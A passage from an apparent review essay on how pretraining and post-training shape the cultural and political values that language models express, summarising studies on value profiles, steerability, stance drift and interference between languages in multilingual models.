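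Small errors can also build up in long answers, because the model learns to predict each token from corpus text but writes by predicting from its own output. A model could predict a Kenyan columnist's next word well and still write a column that no Kenyan would. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) derives a bound under which, in the worst case, even a small cross-entropy gives little control over what a model generates.

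The remaining weakness is missing information about the speaker, which developers can address during pretraining. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models from scratch on English-language news from four continents. For some models, each article's text was preceded by its web address, country and continent, while others were trained on the same articles without these labels. They then asked the models questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census, and labelled each question first with one country and then with another. They counted how often the model preferred the locally correct answer both times.

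With 1 billion parameters, the model switched correctly on 6.0% of the pairs when trained without labels and 7.8% when trained with them. With 3 billion, the figures were 21.4% and 24.1%. Increasing the model's size helped far more than adding labels, as one would expect if capacity limits how many local patterns a model can keep. A single labelled model also predicted each continent's news better than an unlabelled one and came close to models that specialised in one continent. However, the pairs test facts about institutions, which have one right answer per country. Values also vary within a country, so a country label is less informative about them.

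### One network, several authors

A toy experiment in *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) is the clearest demonstration that one network can keep incompatible beliefs apart. Andreas generated 10,000 short documents, each a list of ten statements by a single author. A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and a third believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. The documents included no information about who wrote them.

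A small neural network that Andreas trained on documents from three types of author kept the types distinct. Of the documents it generated, 31% were consistent with the first type, 33% with the second, and 36% only with the third type, which believed everything. Partway through a document, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average internal state for the first type, it produced that type's statements 89% of the time.

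The network had learned to infer the author because doing so improved its predictions, as the formula implies. But the three types had simple beliefs and wrote equal amounts, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to a group that wrote 1% of the text. Andreas also acknowledges that real models infer authors' beliefs much less cleanly.

### A superposition of perspectives

Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) applied this thinking to cultural values and gave the view its name in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*. They argue that a model trained on text by many people contains many perspectives at once, and that every prompt selects one of them, as a measurement in quantum mechanics leaves a particle in one observed state. They therefore reject treating a model as an individual with values of its own. On this view, asking which values the model "really"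 has is a mistake, because every question supplies some context.

Their main evidence is how easily a model's answers change. They gave a 2023 version of ChatGPT standard questionnaires on personal values and on Hofstede's cultural dimensions, in contexts that had nothing to do with values. In one experiment, the questions followed a short conversation about chess, grammar or jokes. In another, they appeared as computer code. Both kinds of context significantly changed the model's scores on every personal and cultural value. It scored higher on indulgence after joking than after discussing grammar, and lower on benevolence when the questions were formatted as C++ code than when they appeared in a chat.

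These results are strong evidence against a model having one fixed set of values. They are weaker evidence that it contains the values of many cultures, because nobody has shown that the answers it gives after C++ code resemble those of any group of people. Kovač and colleagues ask whether a model might produce some perspectives that it did not learn from the training text.

They also tested how well 16 models could change the values they expressed when prompted. Each prompt told the model to answer as a person who cared greatly about certain values. The score was the model's average on those values minus its average on the rest, with both averages scaled from 0 to 1. The best model reached 0.68 on personal values, but none exceeded 0.28 on cultural ones. Since the prompts named the values directly ("high individualism", for example), even a high score would show only that a model can answer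 according to a description, not that it can identify which societies are individualist.

### Training on several languages together

Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, directly compared joint training with separate training. They suspected that values would leak from one language into another, and tested this on mT5, a family of small multilingual models with 0.3 to 1.2 billion parameters. The models filled in the blanks in 237 statements based on the World Values Survey, professionally translated into 13 languages. For example, they had to choose between "important" and "unimportant" in "It is \_\_\_ to do interesting work". A model's 237 probabilities in a language formed that language's value profile.

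The researchers then trained the smallest model further on Bible verses. In some runs, they used 10,000 sentences in one language (Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian). In another, they used 2,500 in each of the four, for the same total. They also ran the experiment with the Quran.

Training on one language pushed the value profiles of all 13 languages in the same direction and made them very similar. Training on several languages together left the profiles more distinct. It also best matched the human pattern of similarities, in that languages tended to have similar profiles in the model when their speakers' countries gave similar survey answers. If sharing parameters inevitably blended values, joint training should have made the profiles more alike. Choenni and colleagues suspect that seeing several languages lets the model preserve the biases specific to each.

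The training verses were translations of the same passages, so the joint run added languages without adding other cultures' opinions. Its result is better evidence that mixed training keeps a model from shifting in one direction than that a model absorbs each culture's values from its text. This reading also fits the finding that, of the answers that changed, on average only 14% did so after training on just one of the languages.

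The profiles also remained poor descriptions of real people, with a low correlation with the survey answers both before and after training. Choenni and colleagues report that training mostly improved the correlation, but it did not reliably bring a language's profile closer to its own country's answers. Averaged over the training languages, Bible text raised the German profile's correlation with German respondents by 0.11 and with Serbian respondents by 0.26. The Urdu, Serbian and Vietnamese profiles all moved away from the answers of Pakistan, Serbia and Vietnam. A model can thus roughly reproduce which cultures resemble each other while describing each of them inaccurately.

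Kim and Baek (2024), in *Exploring Large Language Models on Cross-Cultural Values in Connection with Training Methodology*, studied how model size and pretraining affect how closely models' average answers match those of people in 55 countries. Yi, which was trained on large amounts of both English and Chinese, matched non-Western countries much better than models trained mainly on English. Llama 3, with over 5% of its training text in more than 30 languages other than English, matched Asian countries better than Llama 2 did. The superposition view predicts these results, but the models also differed in other ways. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens and Llama 2 on 2 trillion, and Kim and Baek found that larger models generally did better. They also named the country in every prompt, so they measured what the models could produce when told whose view to give.

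### Drawing out what a model already knows

If a model already contains many cultures' values, a developer should be able to strengthen them without collecting new cultural data. Xu, Leng and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, using a method called CultureSPA. They had Llama-3-8B write about 13,000 survey-style questions, using World Values Survey questions as examples. The model answered each one with no culture named and then as a person from each of 18 countries. Whenever naming the country changed the answer, the researchers kept the new answer as a training example. This gave them 62,127 examples, all generated by the model.

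The model's score measures how closely its answers to the real survey's questions matched the most common answer in each country, with 100 as a perfect match.

| Version of Llama-3-8B | Average score, 18 countries |
|---|---|
| Country not named, no extra training | 62.29 |
| Country named, no extra training | 66.22 |
| Country named, a separate model trained for each country | 66.75 |
| Country named, one model trained for all countries | 67.29 |
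| The same, with training answers that drew on comparisons between cultures | 68.01 |

Most of the improvement came from naming the country, which needs no training. The extra training added one to two points, and one joint model did slightly better than 18 separate ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that the joint model learned how cultures relate to one another. But it was also trained on all 62,127 examples, while each separate model was trained on about 3,450 on average, so more training on survey questions could explain the difference. With only a fifth of the data, the separate models did better.

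The choice of examples mattered more than whether countries shared a model. When Xu and colleagues trained instead on answers that had stayed the same after they named a country, scores fell for Asian and African countries and rose for Canada, Britain, the Netherlands and Australia. This may help explain why Zhang, Xu and Zhang found that training on survey answers from 14 countries flattened the differences between those countries. Xu and colleagues had selected examples in which the country label changed the answer, so the training data gave the model a clear signal to use the label.

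Similarities between countries also became more realistic after training, as their correlation with the survey pattern rose from 0.87 to 0.92. It reached 0.96 when the prompts also contained real survey answers from the country in question, so that figure doesn't come from the model's own knowledge alone.

These results are limited evidence of pluralism because the scoring method uses only each country's most common answer. A model could score 100 while ignoring all disagreement within countries. CultureSPA improves a model's ability to tell national majorities apart when someone names the country, but Xu and colleagues did not test whether it changes the model's default answers.

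### Help from a neighbouring country

Sharing a model might even benefit small cultures, if what it learns about one country transfers to others. *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs* (Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues, 2025) tested this with about 3,200 statements on everyday life in 13 Arab countries, including food, weddings and family relationships. Each statement had one culturally correct ending and two wrong ones. The researchers gave a model just 12 examples from one country, either in the prompt or through brief training, and tested it on all 13.

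The examples improved two multilingual models' results for other countries by about 10% on average. Qwen2.5-7B gained the most consistently on multiple-choice questions, rising from 52% to about 69% with either method. After it was trained on examples from the United Arab Emirates, its internal representation of that country became more distinct and those of other countries barely changed. Its answers still improved for all of them, whereas interference would have made at least some worse.

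However, much of the gain probably had nothing to do with Arab culture, and both models may mainly have learned how to take the test. Putting examples from Papua in Indonesia in the prompt raised Qwen's multiple-choice score to 71%, and American examples raised it to 69%. Gemma-2-9B, which gained 23 points from the short training, had started at 35% on questions with three options, barely better than guessing.

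A second task, in which the model had to rate the correct ending as more likely than the wrong ones, gives a better idea of how much of the effect is cultural. Qwen averaged 32.9% with no examples in the prompt, 35.8% with Arab examples, 35.0% with American ones and 34.2% to 34.5% with Indonesian ones. The advantage of about one point for Arab examples is consistent with some transfer between neighbours, but it is small. Transfer could also be negative, as examples in the prompt lowered the multiple-choice score of ALLaM, a model built for Arabic, by 15 points on average.

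### Knowing a culture and speaking for it

Critics can accept most of this evidence and still object that knowing about a culture's values is different from holding them by default. Nearly every result above depends on a prompt or label specifying whose view the model should give.

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers when a prompt named a country with their answers when it only used the local language. Asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered "orange", but asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered "green". The researchers asked seven models about names, cities and customs, either in the local language alone or in English with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". The models usually gave the local answer at least 10 percentage points more often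 when the prompt named the country. For Aya-8B, which was designed to be multilingual, the gap in Bengali was 68 points. Larger models had smaller gaps. The gap was 37 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 20 points for the 70-billion-parameter version.

The knowledge was therefore already in the models, and adding one word from the culture, such as the name of a local dish or currency, closed most of the gap. In terms of the formula, the models gave too little weight to the local group when the language was the only clue, and the added word largely corrected this.

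Defenders of the superposition view reply that a model's steerability may matter more than its default. No single default could suit both of the invented communities, and even the faithful 26% would give each person an answer drawn at random from other people's opinions. Sorensen and colleagues argue that people want to adapt a model to their own values, and that a model that can't be steered away from one perspective is useless to those who don't share it.

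This shifts work onto people whose values differ from the default. A user in Ankara has to notice that an answer reflects foreign assumptions before correcting it, which a user in Chicago may never need to do. Someone must also decide which perspectives a model may adopt, since few developers would want it to adopt a hateful one on request.

Steering can also distort a culture. Veselovsky and colleagues found that naming the country made models' stories more alike and more stereotyped. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) compared models with survey respondents in 10 countries, using a method from anthropology that estimates how far a group shares the same answers. The models often either missed a real consensus or greatly exaggerated how much people agreed. Steering a model toward a country could therefore erase minority views within it.

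Veselovsky and colleagues tried to avoid the stereotypes by changing the model's internal state instead of the prompt. They measured the difference between Gemma-2-9B's internal activity with and without a sentence naming the country, then added it to the model's activity while it answered ordinary questions. For Turkey, the share of local answers rose from 56% to 70%, compared with 91% when the prompt named the country. Stories written this way were only slightly more alike than those written without any cue, and less stereotyped than those written with an explicit one. A difference calculated from questions about people's names also worked for questions about cities, which suggests that the model has a fairly general mechanism for adapting to a culture. With this method, users don't have to say where they come from, but the developer has to guess, and the language of the prompt is often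 a poor guide.

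## The case that post-training sets the dominant voice

Post-training may be one reason why models' default answers reflect only part of the information they have about a culture. On this view, a pretrained model can write from many perspectives, and post-training makes one of them its usual voice.

If that is right, post-training the same model on different examples should produce different defaults, and prompts should still be able to bring out the perspectives that post-training passed over. The evidence for different defaults is good. Whether prompts can still bring out the other perspectives depends on how strongly the developer trains the model towards one side.

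The first step of post-training, *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), trains the model on example responses. The second, *preference optimisation*, uses pairs of responses, one marked as better than the other. In RLHF, the pairs train the reward model, which predicts ratings. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the main model on the pairs.

### Variety before and after post-training

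Ziaei tested one model at every stage of training. The pretrained Llama 3.1 70B and three successive versions of Tulu 3, an openly released assistant built on it, each answered six WVS questions in the role of survey respondents from 12 countries. The table gives the spread of their answers within countries as a percentage of the human spread.

| Stage | Accuracy | Spread, all countries | Spread, five Western countries | Spread, seven other countries |
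|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 50.3% | 122% | 121% | 122% |
| After SFT | 51.2% | 59% | 81% | 43% |
| After DPO | 49.7% | 64% | 86% | 49% |
| After final reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 60% | 83% | 45% |

SFT removed half the variety and added less than one point of accuracy. It also opened the gap between Western and other countries, which the later stages left in place. All four versions share the same pretraining, so unequal amounts of text can't explain the gap on their own. The imbalance may still contribute, if the pretrained model contained less information about Kenyans than about Britons, leaving SFT less to preserve.

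The pretrained model's answers varied more than people's do, and some of that variety could be noise. But they also came closer to the human distributions than those of any other model in the study, so noise can't explain all of it. The pattern doesn't hold for every model, since in the smaller Qwen 3.5 9B the gap between Western and other countries never exceeded eight points.

On the WVS question of whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, GPT-4o answered 1, "never justifiable", for every person it played, in every country, although the average answer in Kenya is 3.44 out of 10. Most people would welcome that answer as an assistant's default, but here the model had instructions to answer as someone else. It still had information about how answers vary. When Ziaei had GPT-4o estimate the distribution of answers and then sampled from that estimate, the variety returned, but accuracy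 fell by 12 points.

Post-training pushes different models in different directions. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, wrote scenarios in which a model had to choose between following a local custom and allowing a personal wish that conflicts with it. In one, a guest at an Indian dinner would like to start while the food is hot instead of waiting for the host. Compared with their pretrained versions, the instruction-tuned Llama allowed the personal wish much more often and Qwen slightly more often. DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards the custom, Mistral the most. Qwen and DeepSeek both come from Chinese companies, so the developer's country doesn't predict the direction. Borah and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness favours the user's wishes while training for respectful behaviour favours norms, but they didn't test this.

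### Which stage changes a model's stances

Comparing released models shows that something changed during post-training. To find out when, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and tested them at regular intervals. The 550 test questions, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", covered 11 topics and came from a collection of prompts by people in 75 countries.

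A model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic. The model's stance on a topic was the average of these probabilities over the topic's questions. For each stage of training, *drift magnitude* is the change in the probability of a stance from start to end, and *drift time* is the fraction of the stage that passes before the probability gets close to its highest or lowest point.

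Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shifted the models' stances early in training, and the direction depended on the examples. The researchers compared WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, with Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and responses. Training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by one point and of an answer supporting immigration by 15. The Qwen models shifted in the same directions.

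The datasets explain the difference. About 72% of the relevant WildChat responses were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca supported the topic. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach values, but the models also learn the stances in the responses. The stances in WildChat came from an earlier assistant.

Bhatia and colleagues then applied three kinds of preference optimisation, using two popular datasets. They conclude that this stage causes little or no drift, but their figures are less uniform. With one of the datasets, support rose by 5 to 11 points on abortion. On climate change, it rose by 20 points under PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, and by 27 under SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO. Both increases on climate change are larger than Alpaca's effect on immigration.

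Where the drift is small, the reason seems to be the data. In both datasets, the preferred and rejected responses mostly differ in length, tone or style and take nearly the same stance. The DPO loss for one pair shows why this matters:

loss = −log σ( β [ log π(w)/π₀(w) − log π(l)/π₀(l) ] )

Here w is the preferred response, l is the rejected one, π is the model in training and π₀ is the model it started from. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a setting the developer chooses. Training lowers the loss by making w more likely relative to l. If both responses favour immigration, making the model friendlier to immigration raises both terms by about the same amount, so the changes cancel.

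To test this explanation, the researchers built 9,453 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. When training favored the responses supporting immigration, DPO raised the small Llama model's support by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15. When training favored the opposing responses, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition. PPO hardly moved the model in either direction because it penalizes straying from the starting model. The model moved further when the penalty was weaker.

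Preference optimisation can change a model's values, but developers' usual data contains little that would change them. The experiments provide less evidence about minority cultures. Their prompts didn't mention who was asking, so the experiments measured only the model's default values, and Bhatia and colleagues deliberately left out what pretraining contributes.

### When the training examples disagree

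Real training data contains conflicting opinions in unequal amounts. To control those amounts, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took American survey questions on which two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides. They compared Democrats with Republicans, people with more education with people with less, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each pair, they built 11 training sets in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

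The researchers trained three pretrained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in five ways: SFT alone, SFT plus DPO, SFT plus GRPO (a reinforcement learning method that compares several of a model's own answers), and SFT plus both in either order. They scored each model by counting how often it gave each group's majority answer and calculating the first group's share of the total. If 70% of the examples came from Democrats and Democrats' majority answers made up 82% of the total, the model had amplified the imbalance by 12 percentage points.

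On reworded versions of the questions in training, average amplification ranged from 5.5 to 14.2 points, depending on the model and the pair of groups. Part of this comes from counting only the most likely answer, which makes even a perfect model look one-sided. Over the eight unbalanced mixtures between the extremes, a perfect model would show 25 points of amplification on average, and the real models showed about half that. But the effect persisted when the researchers used the models' full probabilities, so the training itself favoured the larger group.

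On questions outside the training set, the models still leaned towards the larger group, but in eight of nine combinations of model and group pair, they leaned less than the training mix did. Amplification therefore seems strongest on the issues developers cover directly. Having the models reason before answering also reduced amplification, bringing their answers close to the proportions in the data.

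The order of training matters when a developer tries to undo a bias. Liu and colleagues retrained 11 versions of Llama whose answers ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of SFT on a roughly even mix of examples from both sides brought every version back to equal agreement with both parties. With DPO, an even mix left them close to where they had started, and correcting a strong lean took a clear majority of examples from the other side. This fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that SFT sets stances and preference optimisation then tends to preserve them.

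A political lean can also spread to models that were never trained on the opinions. The researchers had partisan versions of Llama answer 5,000 school maths problems, then trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models shifted towards their teacher's side on the survey questions. The same happened with two other sets of questions that contained no opinion polling. A developer who uses another company's assistant to write training examples may therefore import that assistant's values, even if the examples look neutral.

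This design can't show what the models' values were before post-training. The pretrained models chose the first option at least 94.9% of the time, regardless of its content, because they hadn't learned the answer format. The groups are also all American, and the design assigns each one a single opinion per question.

### Training a model towards one side

Changing a model's default does little harm if users can still ask for something else. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether users still can after a model is trained towards one side of a cultural disagreement. It tracked which side the model chose by default, whether it could take either side when instructed, and whether it could recognise which answer belonged to which side.

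The questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas based on Hofstede's six dimensions. These contrast hierarchy with equality, individualism with collectivism, planning with tolerance of uncertainty, competition with care, long-term with short-term thinking, and indulgence with restraint. Each question offers a choice between two actions, one for each end of a dimension. For example, a traveller can plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and research students checked them.

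For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each pole, for a total of 12 runs per model and method. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1. They kept all questions about work and family, and a third of the rest, for testing. In the steering test, they described one pole in the prompt and told the model to answer accordingly. In the recognition test, they gave the same description but asked the model which answer expressed it. A model passed a question only if it got both poles right.

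Under SFT, all three models soon chose the trained pole on nearly every new question. They also became worse at following and recognising the opposite pole. The Llama-3.1 figures are averages over the 12 runs. The last column describes a later repair.

| Llama-3.1, questions not used in training | Before | After SFT towards one pole | After further training on recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained pole by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
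| Recognises both poles | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Follows instructions towards both poles | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |

The default starts at 50% because the researchers trained towards each pole in turn. The results were nearly the same for work and family, which the training had left out. The model had therefore learned a general preference, for hierarchy or for caution, and applied it to new subjects.

With DPO, a developer can give a model a one-sided default and still be able to steer it to the other side, if the training is gentle enough. GPT-4.1 mini's default moved almost completely to the trained pole at every training strength tested. At the gentlest setting, the model could still recognise and follow both poles on more than 80% of questions, but at the strongest it could do so on fewer than 25%.

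The effect of RLHF also depended on its strength. Llama-3.1 chose the trained pole 52% of the time under the strongest penalty for moving away from the starting model, hardly more than before RLHF, and 92% of the time under the weakest. This probably explains why PPO did so little in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, where the penalty kept the model close to its starting point. The default was just as one-sided (93%) when raters' preferences were split 75 to 25, and a 55 to 45 split still produced 70%, because strong optimisation can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour.

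### Has the model forgotten the other side?

After SFT, Llama-3.1 could still argue the opposite view in free text, even though it almost never picked the matching option in the multiple-choice test (0.9% steerability). Dierking and colleagues removed the answer options and had another model rate the written responses from 1 to 7, with 4 as balanced and 7 as full agreement with the requested pole. When told to argue against its training, Llama-3.1 scored 6.28 before SFT and 5.12 afterwards, so its answers still leaned toward the requested pole, but less strongly.

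The recognition scores also suggest that the model had learned to favor the trained answer, rather than forgotten the distinction between the poles. A model that had forgotten it and guessed would get both poles right on about a quarter of the questions. Llama-3.1 did so on 11%, as one would expect if it usually picked the trained answer regardless of the prompt. SFT had rewarded this behavior, since the right answer in training never depended on a description in the prompt.

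The repair of the most one-sided versions of Llama-3.1 supports this reading. The researchers trained them only to recognise which answer belonged to which pole. After a few updates, recognition and steerability both rose above 90%, while the default mostly stayed where SFT had put it. The other view returned so quickly that it was probably still in the model. The recognition examples made the right answer depend on the description, much as Xu, Leng and colleagues' CultureSPA used examples in which naming a country changed the answer.

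Dierking and colleagues do not claim that lost recognition causes lost steerability. The two kinds of prompt have similar wording, so practice on one may carry over to the other. After the repair, about 13% of the free-text answers were still unusable, including most of those in one of the 12 runs. They also propose stance-distribution matching, a training method that lets a developer set how often each view appears by default.

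A smaller test with real survey answers gave weaker effects. It used questions that divide very liberal Democrats from very conservative Republicans. Before further training, the model took the liberal side on 82% of the questions and could follow both sides on only 46%. One-sided SFT lowered the share where it could follow both sides to 31%, and training on recognition raised it to 66%. Some of the steerability that a model seems to lack may therefore be easy to add.

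Dierking and colleagues say their setup doesn't describe deployed models, whose post-training combines many objectives and values. They trained on a single contrast so that they could attribute any loss to it. GPT-4.1 mini was already a commercial assistant before the experiment began, and after OpenAI's own post-training it could still follow either pole on most of these questions. Ordinary post-training evidently doesn't have to destroy steerability, at least on everyday dilemmas where both answers are acceptable.

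### Do models take after their developers' countries?

If post-training sets a model's dominant voice, the people who design it might pass on their own culture. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in two American models (GPT-4.1 and Llama 3) and two Chinese ones (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5). They collected 281 statements from Kialo, a debating website, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". They used the four models to label what agreeing with each statement implied on Hofstede's cultural dimensions, and people checked a sample of the labels. They then had each model argue both sides of every statement and state whether it agreed.

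The American models supported banning unpaid internships, while the Chinese models tended to oppose a ban. On all six of Hofstede's dimensions, the two groups of models differed in the same direction as the national scores for the United States and China. Negru and colleagues conclude that models reflect the values of the countries where their developers work.

That comparison used only the statements on which the two groups of models disagreed, which guarantees a difference between the groups but not its direction. The American models also answered in English and the Chinese ones in Chinese, so language could have contributed. The researchers' scores, on a scale from −2 to 2, look quite different when they cover all statements and every model answers in English.

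| Dimension | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of hierarchy | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.22 | −0.07 |
| Individualism | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Competitive achievement | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.65 | 0.00 |
| Avoidance of uncertainty | −0.67 | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.74 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.18 |
| Indulgence | −0.34 | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.61 |

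Llama's score is closer to DeepSeek's than to GPT-4.1's on every dimension. Negru and colleagues note that DeepSeek often looks American and suggest that its developers may have had international users in mind. With two models per country, one exception leaves the national pattern in doubt.

The result on language is firmer. Switching between English and Chinese made no statistically significant difference in 20 of 24 comparisons. The exceptions were two dimensions each for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, including GPT-4.1's long-term orientation, which rose from 0.18 in English to 0.64 in Chinese. Only 24 statements bear on that dimension, so the test could have missed smaller shifts elsewhere, and no Chinese speaker checked the machine translations. Still, the models mostly kept the same profile in both languages, as they would if post-training had given them a single voice.

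Other work finds no national pattern. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared models from American, European, Chinese and joint Saudi–Chinese developers, and all of them clustered near Western countries on a standard survey of values. One of them, AceGPT-7B, was post-trained on Arabic text and still didn't move towards Arab values. This counts against a simple version of the post-training view, in which a developer changes a model's culture by changing the language of the post-training data. But the survey has only ten questions, asked in English, and the paper attributes much of the Western result to the survey itself.

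### What a model brings from pretraining

Even a clear national pattern wouldn't show which stage produced it, because developers in different countries also choose different pretraining text. Negru and colleagues consider post-training the more plausible source, reasoning that nobody is likely to have deliberately slanted a corpus as large as the web. They didn't test this, and a corpus can differ without anyone slanting it. A company that wants its model to write good Chinese will collect more Chinese text, along with the values that text expresses. Kim and Baek's finding that the Chinese–English model Yi closely matched non-Western countries is compatible with this explanation.

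Researchers can separate the effects of pretraining and post-training by holding one fixed and changing the other. Ziaei and Bhatia and colleagues kept the pretrained model the same and changed the post-training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) kept the post-training the same and changed the pretrained model. They studied reward models, which developers usually build from an existing language model.

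Researchers had ten leading reward models score every word in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, with "Love" at the top. Those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and autonomy, such as "Freedom". This difference appeared even between two reward models from the same developer that were trained on the same human preferences. The pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama already showed the same contrast in the probabilities they gave to these words.

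Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. It took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to largely remove it. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma ones after 100,000 pairs.

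Meta and Google are both American companies, so this isn't a difference between national cultures, and a preference for single words is very different from a view on divorce or filial duty. But the difference rules out the idea that pretraining leaves a neutral set of perspectives for post-training to choose from. The pretrained model is already biased, and some of that bias survives in the reward model, which is supposed to represent human raters. A developer who collected a few thousand preferences from Nigerian raters might therefore end up rewarding a blend of what those raters wanted and what the pretrained model already favoured.

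## Do languages compete for room in a shared model?

Sun and colleagues blamed interference for the dilution of minority values but didn't measure it directly. Researchers who build multilingual models have measured it between languages, which are easier to score than values. They measure a model's *loss*, its average penalty per token (a word or piece of a word), on unseen Swahili text and check whether it rises when they add Korean to the training mix. A language isn't a culture, so the results apply to values only by analogy, but they are the most thorough evidence on whether a shared model runs out of room.

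### The curse of multilinguality

In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) trained models of the same size to fill in hidden words in text from between 7 and 100 languages. They then trained each model on English examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it in other languages. Going from 7 to 15 languages improved the results, especially for languages with little text, such as Swahili and Urdu. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in every language. The 7-language model averaged 71.8% accuracy and the 100-language model 67.7%.

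Conneau and colleagues attributed this to two opposing effects. Languages benefit from one another through transfer, but each new language leaves less of the model for the rest. A wider model with 30 languages caught up with the 7-language one, as expected under this explanation. An even wider model with 100 languages still lagged behind, which the researchers attributed to all 100 languages sharing a vocabulary of 150,000 word pieces.

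Nobody actually allots parameters to languages, so "less of the model" is a metaphor. Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov (2020), in *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models*, looked for the competition during training. For any batch of text, the *gradient* lists how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, and training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients for batches in two languages, the researchers measured their agreement as

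cos(g₁, g₂) = g₁ · g₂ / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖).

Two languages' gradients conflict when their dot product is negative, which means a small gradient step that lowers one language's loss raises the other's. Wang and colleagues trained models on English plus one other language and compared the gradients every ten steps. Early in training, Arabic gradients conflicted with English ones, and French gradients did so less strongly. Gradients from two batches of English agreed.

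The bilingual models also did worse than single-language models in five of the six languages tested, all except Swahili. Telugu had only 300,000 sentences of training text, yet its score for recognising names fell from 82.1 to 76.2. Sharing a model therefore doesn't always help small languages, though it seems to help when they have too little text to train a model alone. When the researchers cut French to 100,000 sentences, the bilingual model overtook the French-only one, by 83.2 to 81.7. The cut made almost no difference to the bilingual model's English, so the harm to English didn't depend on the amount of French text.

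All the models apparently trained for the same number of steps, so the bilingual ones had less training in each language, but that can't be the whole explanation. When Wang and colleagues gave each language its own copy of some layers, without extra training, the average score for recognising names rose from 84.7 to 86.5, close to the 86.9 of single-language models. However, when a model was trained on the task in English and tested in another language, it scored 57.4 with shared layers and only 13.8 with separate ones.

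### Adding text without taking any away

Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, ran the largest of the early experiments, with over 10,000 small models and 252 languages. They first trained single-language models on 1 million to 1 billion tokens and fitted a curve relating the amount of text to performance. They then kept the text in a target language fixed and added text from ten other languages. They used the curve to express the effect of the added text as the amount of target-language text that would have had the same effect.

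For languages with 1 million tokens of text, adding 100 million tokens in similar languages helped most. It was like having 33% more text in the original language, so about 300 tokens in similar languages helped as much as one token in the language itself. Adding dissimilar languages was like having 22% more text. For languages with 1 billion tokens, adding another billion in other languages was like deleting 63% of their text in the largest models and 88% in the smallest.

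That pattern suggests that the models had limited capacity, because the target language kept all its text and the harm was smaller in larger models. But the largest model had only 45 million parameters, far fewer than a current assistant. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that larger models are less likely to run out of capacity, though they expected a model with room for dozens of well-documented languages to be impractically large.

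Even very small models show the curse. Rahbar (2026), in *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, trained a model with 1.49 million parameters to turn spellings like "tmrw" into standard words, using up to 12 language datasets. Averaged over the ten datasets where the model helped, its score peaked at two languages and was 40% lower at twelve. When Rahbar capped the total amount of training text, so that each new language displaced text in the others, the score fell by 52%. On Spanish and Italian, which had the fewest examples of words that needed changing, the model introduced more errors than it fixed, but training it with other languages reduced this net harm.

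### Measuring how one language affects another

By 2025, researchers could repeat such experiments with models large enough to be useful. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They took their text from a web corpus of more than 400 languages and measured the loss in 48 of them.

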